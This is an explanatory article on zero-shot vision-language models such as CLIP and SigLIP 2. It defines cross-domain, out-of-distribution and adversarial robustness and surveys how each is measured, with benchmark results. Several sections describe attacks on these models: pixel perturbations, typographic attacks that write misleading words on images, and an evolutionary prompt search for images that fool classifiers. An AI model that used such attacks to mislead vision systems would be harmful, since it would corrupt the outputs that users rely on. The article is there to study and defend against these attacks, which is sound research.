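# Cross-domain generalisation and adversarial robustness in zero-shot vision-language models: what the terms mean and how each is measured

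## What is a zero-shot vision-language model?

A zero-shot vision-language model is a neural network that classifies images by comparing them with written descriptions. The user supplies the class names, and the model picks the one whose description best matches the image. Unlike an ordinary image classifier, it needs no labelled example images of those classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known model of this kind, OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training).

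An ordinary image classifier learns a fixed list of classes. People label a large number of images with, say, 1,000 class names, and training adjusts the network until its 1,000 outputs agree with the labels. Adding another class requires labelling more images and training again, whereas with CLIP it only requires typing the new class's name.

The term "vision-language model" also covers chat systems that take in a picture and write free text about it. CLIP only scores how well a given image and a given text go together, so it cannot write text itself.

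### Two encoders and how they learn

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a phrase into a list of the same length. Each list is called an embedding. Because the lists have the same length, one can compare them directly, as arrows in one space with hundreds of dimensions.

Radford and colleagues built the image encoder in two designs. One is a ResNet, an older type of network that slides small filters across the image. The other is a Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. In names such as ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, which are common in the robustness literature, the letter is the size of the network (B for base, L for large) and the number is the width of a patch in pixels. A ViT-L/14 divides an image of 224 by 224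 pixels into 256 patches, while a ViT-B/32 divides it into 49. The text encoder is also a Transformer, with 63 million parameters in its base size, and accepts at most 76 tokens (words or pieces of words).

OpenAI collected 400 million images from the internet, along with the texts that accompanied them, as training data that nobody had to label by hand. The team first trained a network to write out each caption word by word, but it learned to recognise everyday classes three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted only which words occur in the caption, in any order. Training the network only to find which text belongs to which image was another four times more efficient. CLIP uses this matching task, which is a form of contrastive training.

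Each training step uses a batch of *N* image-text pairs. The two encoders compute an embedding for each image and each text, and comparing every image with every text gives an *N* × *N* table of similarities. The *N* diagonal entries are for the real pairs, and the other *N*² − *N* are for mismatched ones. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the diagonal entries and lower the rest. CLIP used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step included more than a billion mismatched pairings.

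Write $u_i$ for the embedding of image *i* and $v_j$ for the embedding of text *j*, both scaled to length 1. Training then minimises

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_j}} + \log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right text for image *i*, out of all *N* texts. The second is the probability that it gives to the right image for text *i*, out of all *N* images. The factor *s* controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect these probabilities. Training adjusts *s* along with the model's other parameters, up to a limit of 100. The team went through the whole collection 32 times, for a total of 12.8 billion images, counting repeats.

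Picking the right text out of 32,768 is a classification task, even though the procedure uses no predefined list of classes. Each class has one example, and every batch has a new set of classes. Radford and colleagues describe their training this way, and it explains why the trained encoders work as a classifier without further changes.

### From an image to a class name

Zero-shot classification takes four steps.

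1. Write a text for each class, usually by putting the class name into a template such as "a photo of a {class}". The field calls such a text a prompt.
2. Run the prompts through the text encoder, which gives one embedding per class. These stay the same for every image, so it is enough to compute them once.
3. Run the image through the image encoder.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the image embedding and each class embedding, and take the class with the highest value.

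Cosine similarity measures the angle between two arrows and ignores their length. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With $\phi$ for the image encoder, $\psi$ for the text encoder, $x$ for the image and $t_k$ for the prompt of class *k*, the whole rule fits on one line, here in the notation of Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*:

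$$\hat{y} = \underset{k=1,\dots,K}{\arg\max}\ \cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_k)), \qquad \cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and the image shows a cat. With invented similarities, the calculation might run like this:

| Prompt | Cosine similarity | Similarity × 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a cat" | 0.27 | 27 | 95.2% |
| "a photo of a dog" | 0.24 | 24 | 4.7% |
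| "a photo of a horse" | 0.19 | 19 | 0.03% |

The answer is "cat", the label with the highest similarity. The last column applies the same exponential rule as in training, with *s* = 100, so the value for "cat" is $e^{27}/(e^{27}+e^{24}+e^{19})$, or 0.952. This step never changes which label ranks first, but it makes a lead of 0.03 look like near certainty. A small turn of the image embedding could reverse that lead. If the similarity for "cat" dropped to 0.25 and the one for "dog" rose to 0.26, the answer would be "dog". Replacing the photograph with a sketch can turn the embedding in this way, and so can deliberately changing the pixels.

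The rule also always picks one of the listed classes, even when none of them fits. With the same three prompts, it labels a picture of a fox as cat, dog or horse.

Since the classifier consists of text, its accuracy depends on the wording of the prompts as well as on the model. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has one class for the cranes that fly and another for the cranes on building sites, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them. Bare names also differ from the training data, in which images usually came with full sentences. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points over the names alone. Averaging the text embeddings of 80 different templates, such as "a photo of a big {label}" and "a photo of a small ...", added another 3.5 points. For satellite images, the template "a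 satellite photo of a {label}" helped. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) still used the plain template to classify images in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, in an audit that covered 22 models.

### The meaning of "zero-shot"

In computer vision, zero-shot learning traditionally meant recognising categories that were absent from the training data. Radford and colleagues use the term more broadly, for results on a test dataset when the model trained on no labelled images from that dataset, and this is the usual sense for CLIP-type models. This definition does not restrict what else the training data contains, and some of the 400 million web images used to train CLIP were near-copies of test images. A search for duplicates found some overlap with 26 of 35 test datasets.

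In one experiment, five people sorted 3,669 photographs of cats and dogs into 37 breeds. They averaged 54% correct with no example pictures and 76% with one example per breed. Zero-shot CLIP scored 93.5%. It hadn't trained on any labels from that dataset either, but people often post captioned pictures of their pets on the web, so CLIP was presumably much more familiar with the breeds than the participants were.

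CLIP can do worse on kinds of images that are rare on the web. Its training data contained almost no images like the handwritten digits of MNIST, an easy test. CLIP classified 88% of the digits correctly, fewer than logistic regression, a simple statistical model, working on the raw pixels. A result is called "zero-shot" whether or not similar images were common in the training data.

Zero-shot tests also differ in what is new to the model. CIFAR-10, for instance, contains tiny pictures in ten common classes, such as dogs and ships. Web captions cover those classes thoroughly, so a zero-shot test on CIFAR-10 mostly measures how well the model handles a new source of images. Radford and colleagues also interpret such tests as evidence about changed data more than about new tasks.

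Labels can still influence the development of a zero-shot model. While developing CLIP, the team repeatedly checked its accuracy on full validation sets, often with thousands of labelled images, which Radford and colleagues concede is unrealistic for a true zero-shot setting. The labels did not train the network, but they guided its developers' choices. A later CLIP-type model, DFN, depends on labels more directly. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *SigLIP 2* that DFN's developers used a data filter they had tuned on ImageNet, so the model's "zero-shot" score on ImageNet is partly due to that dataset.

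### ImageNet as the reference test

The version of ImageNet that nearly everyone uses has 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to household objects, with 1.28 million labelled training images and a separate test set. The standard measure is the share of test images for which the model's first answer is correct. Almost every image model has an ImageNet score, and several tests on changed data share its classes, so researchers use it as the baseline for describing gains or losses on other datasets.

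Before CLIP, the best comparable zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 11.5%, from a 2017 system named Visual N-Grams. CLIP's best version reached 76.2%, about the same as the original ResNet-50, which was trained on all 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images. Comparing the two models on other kinds of images is useful for studying robustness because they score about equally on ImageNet but only ResNet-50 learned from it.

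Smaller versions of CLIP score lower. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) reports 59.9% with a ResNet-50 image encoder, 63.4% with a ViT-B/32 and 66.9% with a ViT-B/16. Tschannen and colleagues report 68.3% for CLIP with a ViT-B/16. Different prompts or image resizing probably explain the gap, which is a reason not to read much into a one-point difference between two papers.

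ImageNet is also a favourable test for CLIP. Radford and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP on 27 datasets with a simple classifier trained with labels on ResNet-50 features. CLIP did better on 16, including ImageNet. It did badly on satellite images, counting objects and finding tumours in images of lymph nodes.

### After CLIP, and inside larger models

Later models, including Google DeepMind's SigLIP 2 and TIPSv2 (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *TIPSv2*) and Meta's Perception Encoder, keep the two encoders and the shared space but change the training. SigLIP 2 learns to label each image-text pair separately as a match or a mismatch, and is trained on 10 billion images. Its largest version reaches 85.0% on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for CLIP's ViT-L/14. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Perception Encoder* that Meta's model does better than SigLIP 2 on zero-shot image tasks.

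Many chat systems that accept pictures also use CLIP-type image encoders. The encoder is connected to a language model, which receives image embeddings alongside words. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two open models that robustness researchers often test, use CLIP's ViT-L/14 unchanged. Qwen3-VL's developers started from the released weights of SigLIP 2 and trained them further, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

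According to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), a separately trained encoder was still the most common arrangement in November 2026. However, the developers of Kimi K3 trained its encoder from scratch together with the language model, and Gemma 4 has no separate encoder. In controlled experiments, Brown and colleagues found that training the encoder separately brought little advantage for the same total computation, so the field may well come to depend less on CLIP-type encoders.

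Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* that such an encoder, where one is used, determines which visual information reaches the language model. The combined model also inherits the encoder's weaknesses. When Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA with tiny changes to the pixels, its captioning score on a standard set of photographs fell from 115.5 to 4.0. They then replaced the CLIP encoder with a version hardened against such attacks and left the language model unchanged, and the score under attack rose to 53.6.

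## How do cross-domain, out-of-distribution and adversarial robustness differ?

An image classifier is robust if it stays accurate when its input changes, and the kinds of robustness differ in which changes they cover. Cross-domain generalisation is accuracy on images from another source or in another style, such as sketches instead of photographs, when the classes stay the same. Adversarial robustness is accuracy on images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error. Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness is the general term for staying accurate on data that differ from the training data.

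A distribution here is a source of labelled images, together with how often each kind of image occurs in it. ImageNet photographs come from one distribution, and pencil sketches of the same objects come from another. A distribution shift is any difference between the training and test distributions.

Researchers disagree on whether adversarial attacks count as a distribution shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, class adversarial examples as a "synthetic" distribution shift, alongside noise and blur, because all of these modify existing images. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also treats adversarial generalisation as a form of out-of-distribution generalisation. But Wang and colleagues list distribution shifts and adversarial attacks separately. Separating them is more practical for reading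 results, because researchers calculate the two kinds of score differently.

| Property | What changes | Who or what chooses the change | Size of the change | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-domain generalisation | Source or style; the classes stay the same | Whoever collected the test images | No fixed limit, as long as the label still fits | Average over images |
| Cross-dataset transfer | The classes, and usually the source or style too | Whoever collected the dataset | No fixed limit | Average over images, then often over datasets |
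| Robustness to common corruptions | Noise, blur, weather effects, compression | A program that ignores the model | Preset severity levels, often plainly visible | Average over images, corruptions and severities |
| Adversarial robustness | Pixel values | An attacker searching for this model's errors | At most ε, for instance 4/255 per pixel value | Worst case for each image, then average over images |
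| Zero-shot adversarial robustness | Pixel values, on datasets that did not train the defence | The dataset's collector and the attacker | At most ε from each test image | Worst case for each image, then average over images and datasets |

### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

Write $f(x)$ for the class that the model picks for image $x$, and $y$ for the correct class. The bracket $[f(x)=y]$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy on a shifted distribution $Q$ is then the average of this bracket over images from $Q$:

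$$\mathrm{Acc}_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,\big[f(x)=y\big]$$

An adversarial test starts from images of some distribution $P$, which may be the ordinary test set, and lets an attacker add a perturbation $\delta$ to each one:

$$\mathrm{Rob}_{P,\varepsilon}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\ \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]$$

The number ε is the perturbation budget. In the most common version, $\|\delta\|$ is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, each on a scale of 255 steps. With ε = 4/255, the attacker may change every value by up to four steps. Other versions limit the overall length of $\delta$ instead.

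The minimum makes this a worst-case score, in which an image counts as correct only if the model is right for every allowed perturbation. The score is still averaged over $P$, so the attacker chooses how to alter each image but not which images are in the test.

Suppose a model classifies eight of ten photographs correctly, but for five of those eight, an attacker finds a perturbation within the budget that changes the answer. The model's clean accuracy (its accuracy on unaltered images) is 80%, and its robust accuracy is 30%. The same model may classify six of ten sketches correctly, and this 60% accuracy on the new domain can't be calculated from the other two figures.

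An adversarial score should also be reported with a description of the attacker. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes an attacker by its goal, its strategy space (the changes it may make) and its knowledge of the model. For example, a "white-box" attacker knows the model's design and weights, and can calculate which pixel changes raise the model's error fastest. By contrast, someone who collects sketches for a test set doesn't use the model's weights.

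A model's robustness depends greatly on whether a change is random or chosen against the model. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reviews a theoretical result for classifiers whose decision boundary, the border between two predicted classes, is nearly flat around an image. For an image with $D$ pixel values, random noise must be about $\sqrt{D}$ times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the predicted class, up to a constant factor. For an image with 150,528 values, $\sqrt{D}$ is about 388. A classifier can therefore rarely be fooled by random noise of a given length and still fail on nearly every image when an attacker chooses the direction of a perturbation of the same length.

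### Two limits on robust accuracy

Two limits follow directly from the formula, whatever the model.

Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy on the same images. The attacker may choose $\delta=0$, which leaves the image as it is, so the minimum is at most $[f(x)=y]$ for every image. Averaging over the images preserves the inequality:

$$\mathrm{Rob}_{P,\varepsilon}(f)\le\mathrm{Acc}_P(f)$$

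Robust accuracy also cannot rise as ε increases. Every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is still allowed at 4/255, and the minimum over a larger set cannot be higher. At ε = 0, no change is allowed, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy.

These limits apply to the exact worst case, which researchers can only estimate by running attacks. A poor attack may miss perturbations that would fool the model, or even turn a wrong answer into a right one. If published robust accuracy rises with ε or exceeds clean accuracy, either the attack is flawed or the accuracies were measured on different images.

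The gap between the two accuracies has a name of its own. Dong, Liu and colleagues, in *Confound from All Sides, Distill with Resilience*, use a standard decomposition of robust risk, which is the share of images that the model gets wrong under the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\underbrace{1-\mathrm{Rob}_{P,\varepsilon}}_{\text{robust risk}}=\underbrace{1-\mathrm{Acc}_P}_{\text{natural risk}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Acc}_P-\mathrm{Rob}_{P,\varepsilon}}_{\text{boundary risk}}$$

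Natural risk is the share of images that the model misclassifies without any attack. Boundary risk is the share that it classifies correctly but would misclassify after some change of size at most ε. In the ten-photograph example, the robust risk of 70% is the sum of 20% natural risk and 50% boundary risk. A defence can raise robust accuracy by reducing either one.

This inequality need not hold across different distributions. Robust accuracy on photographs may be higher or lower than clean accuracy on sketches, because no allowed perturbation turns a photograph into a sketch.

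### Both as worst cases over a set of distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), a branch of optimisation theory, puts both properties in the same form. It replaces the single test distribution with a set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible ones, called the uncertainty set, and judges a model by its loss on the worst of them:

$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

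Here $\ell$ is a loss, for instance 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The contents of $\mathcal{U}$ determine which kind of robustness the expression describes.

For cross-domain generalisation, $\mathcal{U}$ is a family of domains. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defines the problem as learning from samples of a few domains while keeping the loss low on the worst domain in the whole family, including domains the model has never seen. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) defines the set as every mixture of a list of known groups. If the groups were photographs and sketches, the set would include a test set of 70% photographs and 30% sketches. Allowing mixtures does not raise the worst-case loss, because the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on its parts and cannot exceed the largest of them. But this set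 contains only mixtures, as *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) explains when contrasting it with methods that try to extrapolate. Satellite images are not a mixture of photographs and sketches, so good results on both do not guarantee good results on satellite images.

For adversarial robustness, $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution that results from moving each image of $P$ by at most ε, a set called an ∞-Wasserstein ball. A survey, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), shows that the worst expected loss over this ball equals the average loss on $P$ when an attacker perturbs every image separately. This holds because each image has its own budget, so the worst perturbations of the individual images together produce the worst distribution. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves the equality for losses that take finitely many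 values, which includes counting errors.

Other Wasserstein balls limit a kind of average movement, so an adversary could leave most images unchanged and move a few a long way. Robustness over such a ball is a stricter requirement than ordinary adversarial robustness.

The two uncertainty sets barely overlap in practice. Turning a photograph into a black-and-white sketch changes many pixel values by more than half the brightness scale, far more than a budget of 4/255 allows. A worst-case score is a guaranteed minimum for everything inside its own set, as both Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* emphasise, but not for anything outside it.

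Researchers can write down $\mathcal{U}$ exactly for an attack, but nobody has an equally exact description of "all images that still show the same thing". Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues consider this the main formal difference between the fields, and note that most common corruptions also lack a proper mathematical description. Researchers who want to train for unknown shifts therefore have to guess at $\mathcal{U}$. According to *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025), a set that is too broad makes the model overly conservative and a poor fit to its data, while one that is too narrow leaves out shifts that matter.

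Published cross-domain scores are usually averages, although the theory concerns the worst case. PACS, a common test, contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes. Researchers train a model on three of the domains and test it on the fourth, then repeat this for each domain. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* reproduces results for a small ResNet that scored 96.28% on photographs, 78.96% on paintings, 73.93% on cartoons and 70.59% on sketches. The average is 79.94%, whereas the definition from DRO would give the lowest score, 70.59%. The average hides the weak result on sketches. However, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) points out that one very hard domain can dominate the worst-case score, so two models that score equally on that domain look the same even if one is much better on the others.

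### When the classes change as well

Many evaluations of CLIP-type models use unrelated datasets covering pet breeds, car models, kinds of food, textures and satellite images. These tests measure cross-dataset transfer, in which the classes change from one dataset to the next and the domain often changes too.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* treats a change of classes as a change of task, which it describes as much harder than a change of domain alone. Task and domain usually change together, but either can change without the other. A model that learns the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and is then tested on 5 to 9 from the same collection faces a new task in the same domain. In PACS, the domain changes while the task stays the same.

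The distinction affects how to interpret a low score. If CLIP recognises a guitar in a photograph but not in a sketch, the most likely cause is the style of the image, because the class name and prompt are the same in both tests. If CLIP does well on pets and badly on satellite images, the cause may be the overhead view, class names that rarely appear in web captions, or classes that are hard to tell apart. Datasets also differ in chance accuracy, which is 50% on a two-class test for tumour tissue and about 0.25% on SUN397, which has 397 kinds of scene. An average over such datasets is a reasonable measure of general usefulness, but a poor measure of how well a model handles a change of style.

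### Zero-shot adversarial robustness

The term "zero-shot adversarial robustness" combines resistance to attack with transfer to other datasets. In a typical experiment, researchers fine-tune a pretrained CLIP model on adversarial examples made from ImageNet. They then attack the model on datasets they did not use for fine-tuning. The score is high only if the model recognises the new classes and keeps its answers under attack.

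Dong and colleagues, for example, used ImageNet images with perturbations of up to 2/255 to make CLIP models more robust, then tested the models on 14 other datasets, including flowers, aircraft, food, textures and satellite images. They call the result "zero-shot (out-of-distribution)" robustness, where "out-of-distribution" means outside the data used for the defence. CLIP's original training data may well have included similar images, and the attack is still a small pixel perturbation.

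In one comparison, they tested a hardened model on ImageNet and on three of the other datasets: scenes, flowers and the 100 small-image classes of CIFAR-100. Applying the decomposition of robust risk to their figures, with the stronger of their two attacks, gives:

| Test data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural risk | Boundary risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.28% | 35.72% | 40.72% | 23.56% |
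| Average of three other datasets | 55.74% | 24.05% | 44.26% | 31.69% |

Robust accuracy is 11.67 points lower on the other datasets. Only 3.54 of those points come from lower clean accuracy. The other 8.13 come from images that the model classifies correctly when they are clean but misclassifies when they are attacked. In this case, the model's accuracy on clean images carried over to new datasets better than its resistance to attack did.

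The two ingredients can also move in opposite directions. Dong and colleagues varied a training setting that trades the strength of the training attacks against their variety. Moving this setting across the tested range raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 35.19% to 36.13% but lowered it on the other three datasets from 24.37% to 23.69%. Differences of less than a point are weak evidence, but choosing by ImageNet accuracy alone would have led to the wrong setting for zero-shot use.

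*Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (2022) uses nearly the same phrase to mean something else. It treats different attack methods as the "domains" and studies whether a model trained against some attacks withstands others. When a title includes "OOD adversarial robustness", readers have to check whether the images or the attacks are new.

### Natural adversarial examples

Some well-known tests have features of both a domain shift and an attack. ImageNet-A, for example, is a set of "natural adversarial examples" made up of unaltered photographs.

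*Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes the procedure. The researchers downloaded labelled photographs from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and ran them through ResNet-50 classifiers. They deleted every image that these classifiers got right, and every image for which either classifier gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. This left 8,925 of 81,413 dragonfly photographs. They then kept at most 15 cases of each confusion, such as a Persian cat mistaken for a lynx, so that a few common errors would not dominate. Finally, people selected clear images that showed a single class. The resulting dataset has 7,500 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. People recognise about 90% of them, according to Jia and colleagues.

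ImageNet-A is close to a worst case by design for a ResNet-50, and Wang and colleagues measured 0.81% accuracy for one with standard ImageNet training. For any other model, it is a fixed collection of difficult photographs, on which a standard ViT-B/16 scored 50.64% and CLIP with the same architecture 49.39%. No attacker searches for the new model's errors, and there is no perturbation limit ε. ImageNet-A is therefore a distribution shift, though an unusually selective one, and Taori and colleagues put it in a separate category of "adversarially filtered" shifts. A good score on it does not show that a model resists attack. The same CLIP model had 0% accuracy when Wang and colleagues let a white-box attacker change pixel values by up to 8/255.

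Unaltered images can also form a true worst-case test. Taori and colleagues include sets of neighbouring video frames that look nearly the same to a person. Each model is scored on the frame it handles worst in each set, so the frame used depends on the model under test. Whether the images have been modified is therefore separate from whether the score is an average or a worst case.

Common-corruption benchmarks alter the pixels of test images and usually average the model's score over all the altered versions. ImageNet-C, for example, applies 15 types of corruption, including blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of the test set. The changes are often much larger than an adversarial budget would allow, but the program that makes them doesn't use any information about the model.

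### Typographic attacks

In a typographic attack, someone writes a misleading word on an object or an image. CLIP-type models are especially vulnerable because they learned from images and text together, and a picture of a written word can affect them much as a picture of the thing it names does.

Wang and colleagues built a test called ImageNet-T by adding words to the images in the ImageNet validation set. For each image, they picked a wrong class at random and wrote its name at eight random positions, always in the same style of lettering. For example, an image of a bald eagle might have the word "boathouse" written on it. They compared CLIP with standard models, which had learned from ImageNet labels and had not been trained to connect images with text.

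| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNet-T | Images assigned to the written class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.13% | 68.66% | 0.03% |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 59.85% | 22.61% | 40.42% |
| ViT-B/16, standard | 84.20% | 80.05% | 0.02% |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 66.94% | 45.59% | 25.07% |

The standard models lost a few points, presumably because the lettering covers parts of the object, and they almost never chose the written class. CLIP lost 21 points with the ViT-B/16 and 37 with the ResNet-50, and it often gave the written word as its answer.

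Wang and colleagues summarise the result as a drop of 34.7%. This is the average gap between CLIP and the standard models across ImageNet-T and a similar version of CIFAR-10, not the accuracy CLIP loses on ImageNet-T when the words appear. The CIFAR-10 results are also harder to interpret because the images are tiny, so the words probably hide much of the object. Even the standard ResNet-50 reached only 13.90% accuracy on them, although it chose the written class for just 8.16% of the images.

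A typographic attack is meant to fool the model, as an ordinary adversarial attack is, but the test differs in most other respects. The lettering is visible and may completely change the pixels beneath it, so a per-pixel limit such as 4/255 doesn't apply. ImageNet-T uses random words and positions and requires only knowledge of the list of classes, so the score is an average over random words. An attacker who tried many words on each image and kept the most damaging one would lower accuracy further.

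### OOD detection is a different task

OOD detection has a similar name but aims to recognise inputs that the model should not classify at all. On its own, a zero-shot classifier always picks one of the listed classes. A detector computes a score $T(x)$ for each image, such as the probability of the top class, and rejects the image if the score falls below a threshold.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, distinguish two kinds of shift. In a label-space shift, the image belongs to none of the known classes. In an input-space shift, the class is known but the image has changed, for instance into a cartoon. Conventional tests of out-of-distribution detection use the first kind, while tests of cross-domain generalisation use the second. Even an excellent detector of unusual images would be useless for cross-domain generalisation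 if it refused to classify any sketch.

The metrics also differ. AUROC is the probability that a random image of a known class gets a higher score than a random image of an unknown class. FPR95 is the share of unknown-class images that the system accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known-class images. Neither metric measures whether the classifier labels images correctly. Zhu and colleagues object that accepting an image the classifier mislabels can therefore improve a detector's score.

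In tests on a ResNet-50, the ranking of two methods for deciding which images to accept depended on whether the goal was to spot new classes or to avoid wrong answers. When every ImageNet validation image counted as one to accept, the simple method of using the top probability had an FPR95 27.54% worse than that of GradNorm, a newer method. When only correctly classified images counted, the simple method was 16.55% better.

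"Natural Adversarial Examples", the paper that introduced ImageNet-A, also introduced ImageNet-O for out-of-distribution detection. The images in ImageNet-O belong to none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but a ResNet-50 confidently assigns each of them to one. A score on ImageNet-O measures how well a model detects such images, whereas a score on ImageNet-A measures classification.

### An audit of natural variations in 2026

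In their audit, Jia and colleagues tested 22 CLIP-type models on several of these borderline cases. The models were four versions of CLIP, four of SigLIP 2, four of BLIP-2 (which connects an image encoder to a language model), four of PaLiGemma 2 (which combines a SigLIP encoder with a language model) and six of "robust CLIP" (CLIP trained further on adversarial examples).

The test images were of three types. The first was typographic attacks, which included images with digitally added text and RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading labels physically attached. The second was difficult photographs from ImageNet-A. The third was a new set of generated pictures of ten kinds of animal, called "natural language-induced adversarial examples" in the audit.

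To make this last set, Jia and colleagues started with 20 text prompts per animal and gave them to an image generator. A genetic algorithm recombined and altered the prompts over eight generations, keeping those whose images most often fooled a classifier while still resembling the right animal. One resulting prompt describes two green dogs wearing clothes and stretching on a foggy day. More than 84% of the images generated from the final prompts fooled the classifier used in the search.

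In zero-shot classification, CLIP scored 38.25% on the generated animals, where guessing would give 10%. Robust CLIP scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, both lower than ordinary CLIP. SigLIP 2 scored highest on nearly every set. The test excluded BLIP-2 because it isn't designed for classification with prompts.

The other two tasks were segmentation (marking the pixels that belong to a named object) and answering questions about an image. SigLIP 2 was the most stable model in segmentation and was also comparatively stable in question answering. Added text had little effect on BLIP-2's segmentation, which was generally poor. In question answering, the BLIP-2 versions built on the language model FLAN-T5 withstood misleading text better than those built on OPT, another language model.

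The score on the generated animals needs the most caution. The search kept prompts because they caused errors, which partly explains the low accuracy, and the label "natural" poorly fits images such as green dogs in clothes. The search also used CLIP to check that each image still resembled the right animal, although CLIP was one of the models under test. For the other two tasks, software produced the reference answers on ImageNet-A and on the generated animals, so some apparent errors may be due to wrong reference answers.

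SigLIP 2's lead is hard to attribute to one cause because the model differs from CLIP in both training data and training method. Size may also play a part. In tests by Wang and colleagues, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A ranged from 22.75% with a ResNet-50 to 56.41% with a much larger ResNet. The comparison between CLIP and robust CLIP is cleaner because robust CLIP starts from CLIP's weights, but the models compared must still be similar in size. In this comparison, training against small pixel changes was associated with lower accuracy on difficult photographs and on objects with misleading labels.

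## How is accuracy on new domains and shifted data measured?

Researchers measure robustness to distribution shift by scoring a model on two sets of images: a standard set, usually ImageNet for CLIP-type models, and a set that differs from it in some chosen respect. The verdict depends on what the second set changes and on how one compares the two scores. The best-known test sets are these:

| Test set | What changes | Images | Classes |
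|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs from the same source | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-R | Medium, such as paintings, toys or origami | 30,000 | 200 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Drawings instead of photographs | About 50,000 | 1,000 |
| ObjectNet | Background, rotation and camera angle | 50,000 | 313, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet |
| PACS | Photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
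| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures, everyday photographs | About 15,500 | 65 |
| DomainNet | Six styles, from photographs to quick doodles | About 590,000 | 345 |
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, weather effects, compression | 75 altered copies of the ImageNet validation set | 1,000 |
| LAION-C | Six artificial distortions | About 131,000 | 16 |

### Shifted versions of ImageNet

ImageNet-V2 is a new test set built to match the original ImageNet test set as closely as possible. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the original procedure. They took photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr in about the same years, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Models still scored roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower in accuracy than on the original test set. Chance cannot explain this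 drop, since the sampling error on 10,000 images is about one point.

Recht and colleagues conclude that models lose accuracy on the new images because those images are slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, models scored almost exactly as they had on the old ones. If years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images, newer models should have lost more accuracy than older ones, but they tended to lose slightly less, and the ranking hardly changed. People do about equally well on both sets, according to Taori and colleagues, so the extra difficulty seems to be specific to the models.

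ImageNet-R (for "renditions") depicts ImageNet classes in other media, such as embroidery, graffiti and tattoos. Its collectors searched for terms like these, mainly on Flickr (*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2021). ImageNet's creators had asked for photographs only, so these pictures are new to a model trained only on ImageNet. The 200 classes are not a random sample of ImageNet's 1,000. Strawberries were included partly because pictures of them are easier to find than pictures of radiators, according to *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), which introduced the set. Using all 1,000 classes would also have required annotators to tell a drawn Norwich terrier from a drawn Norfolk terrier.

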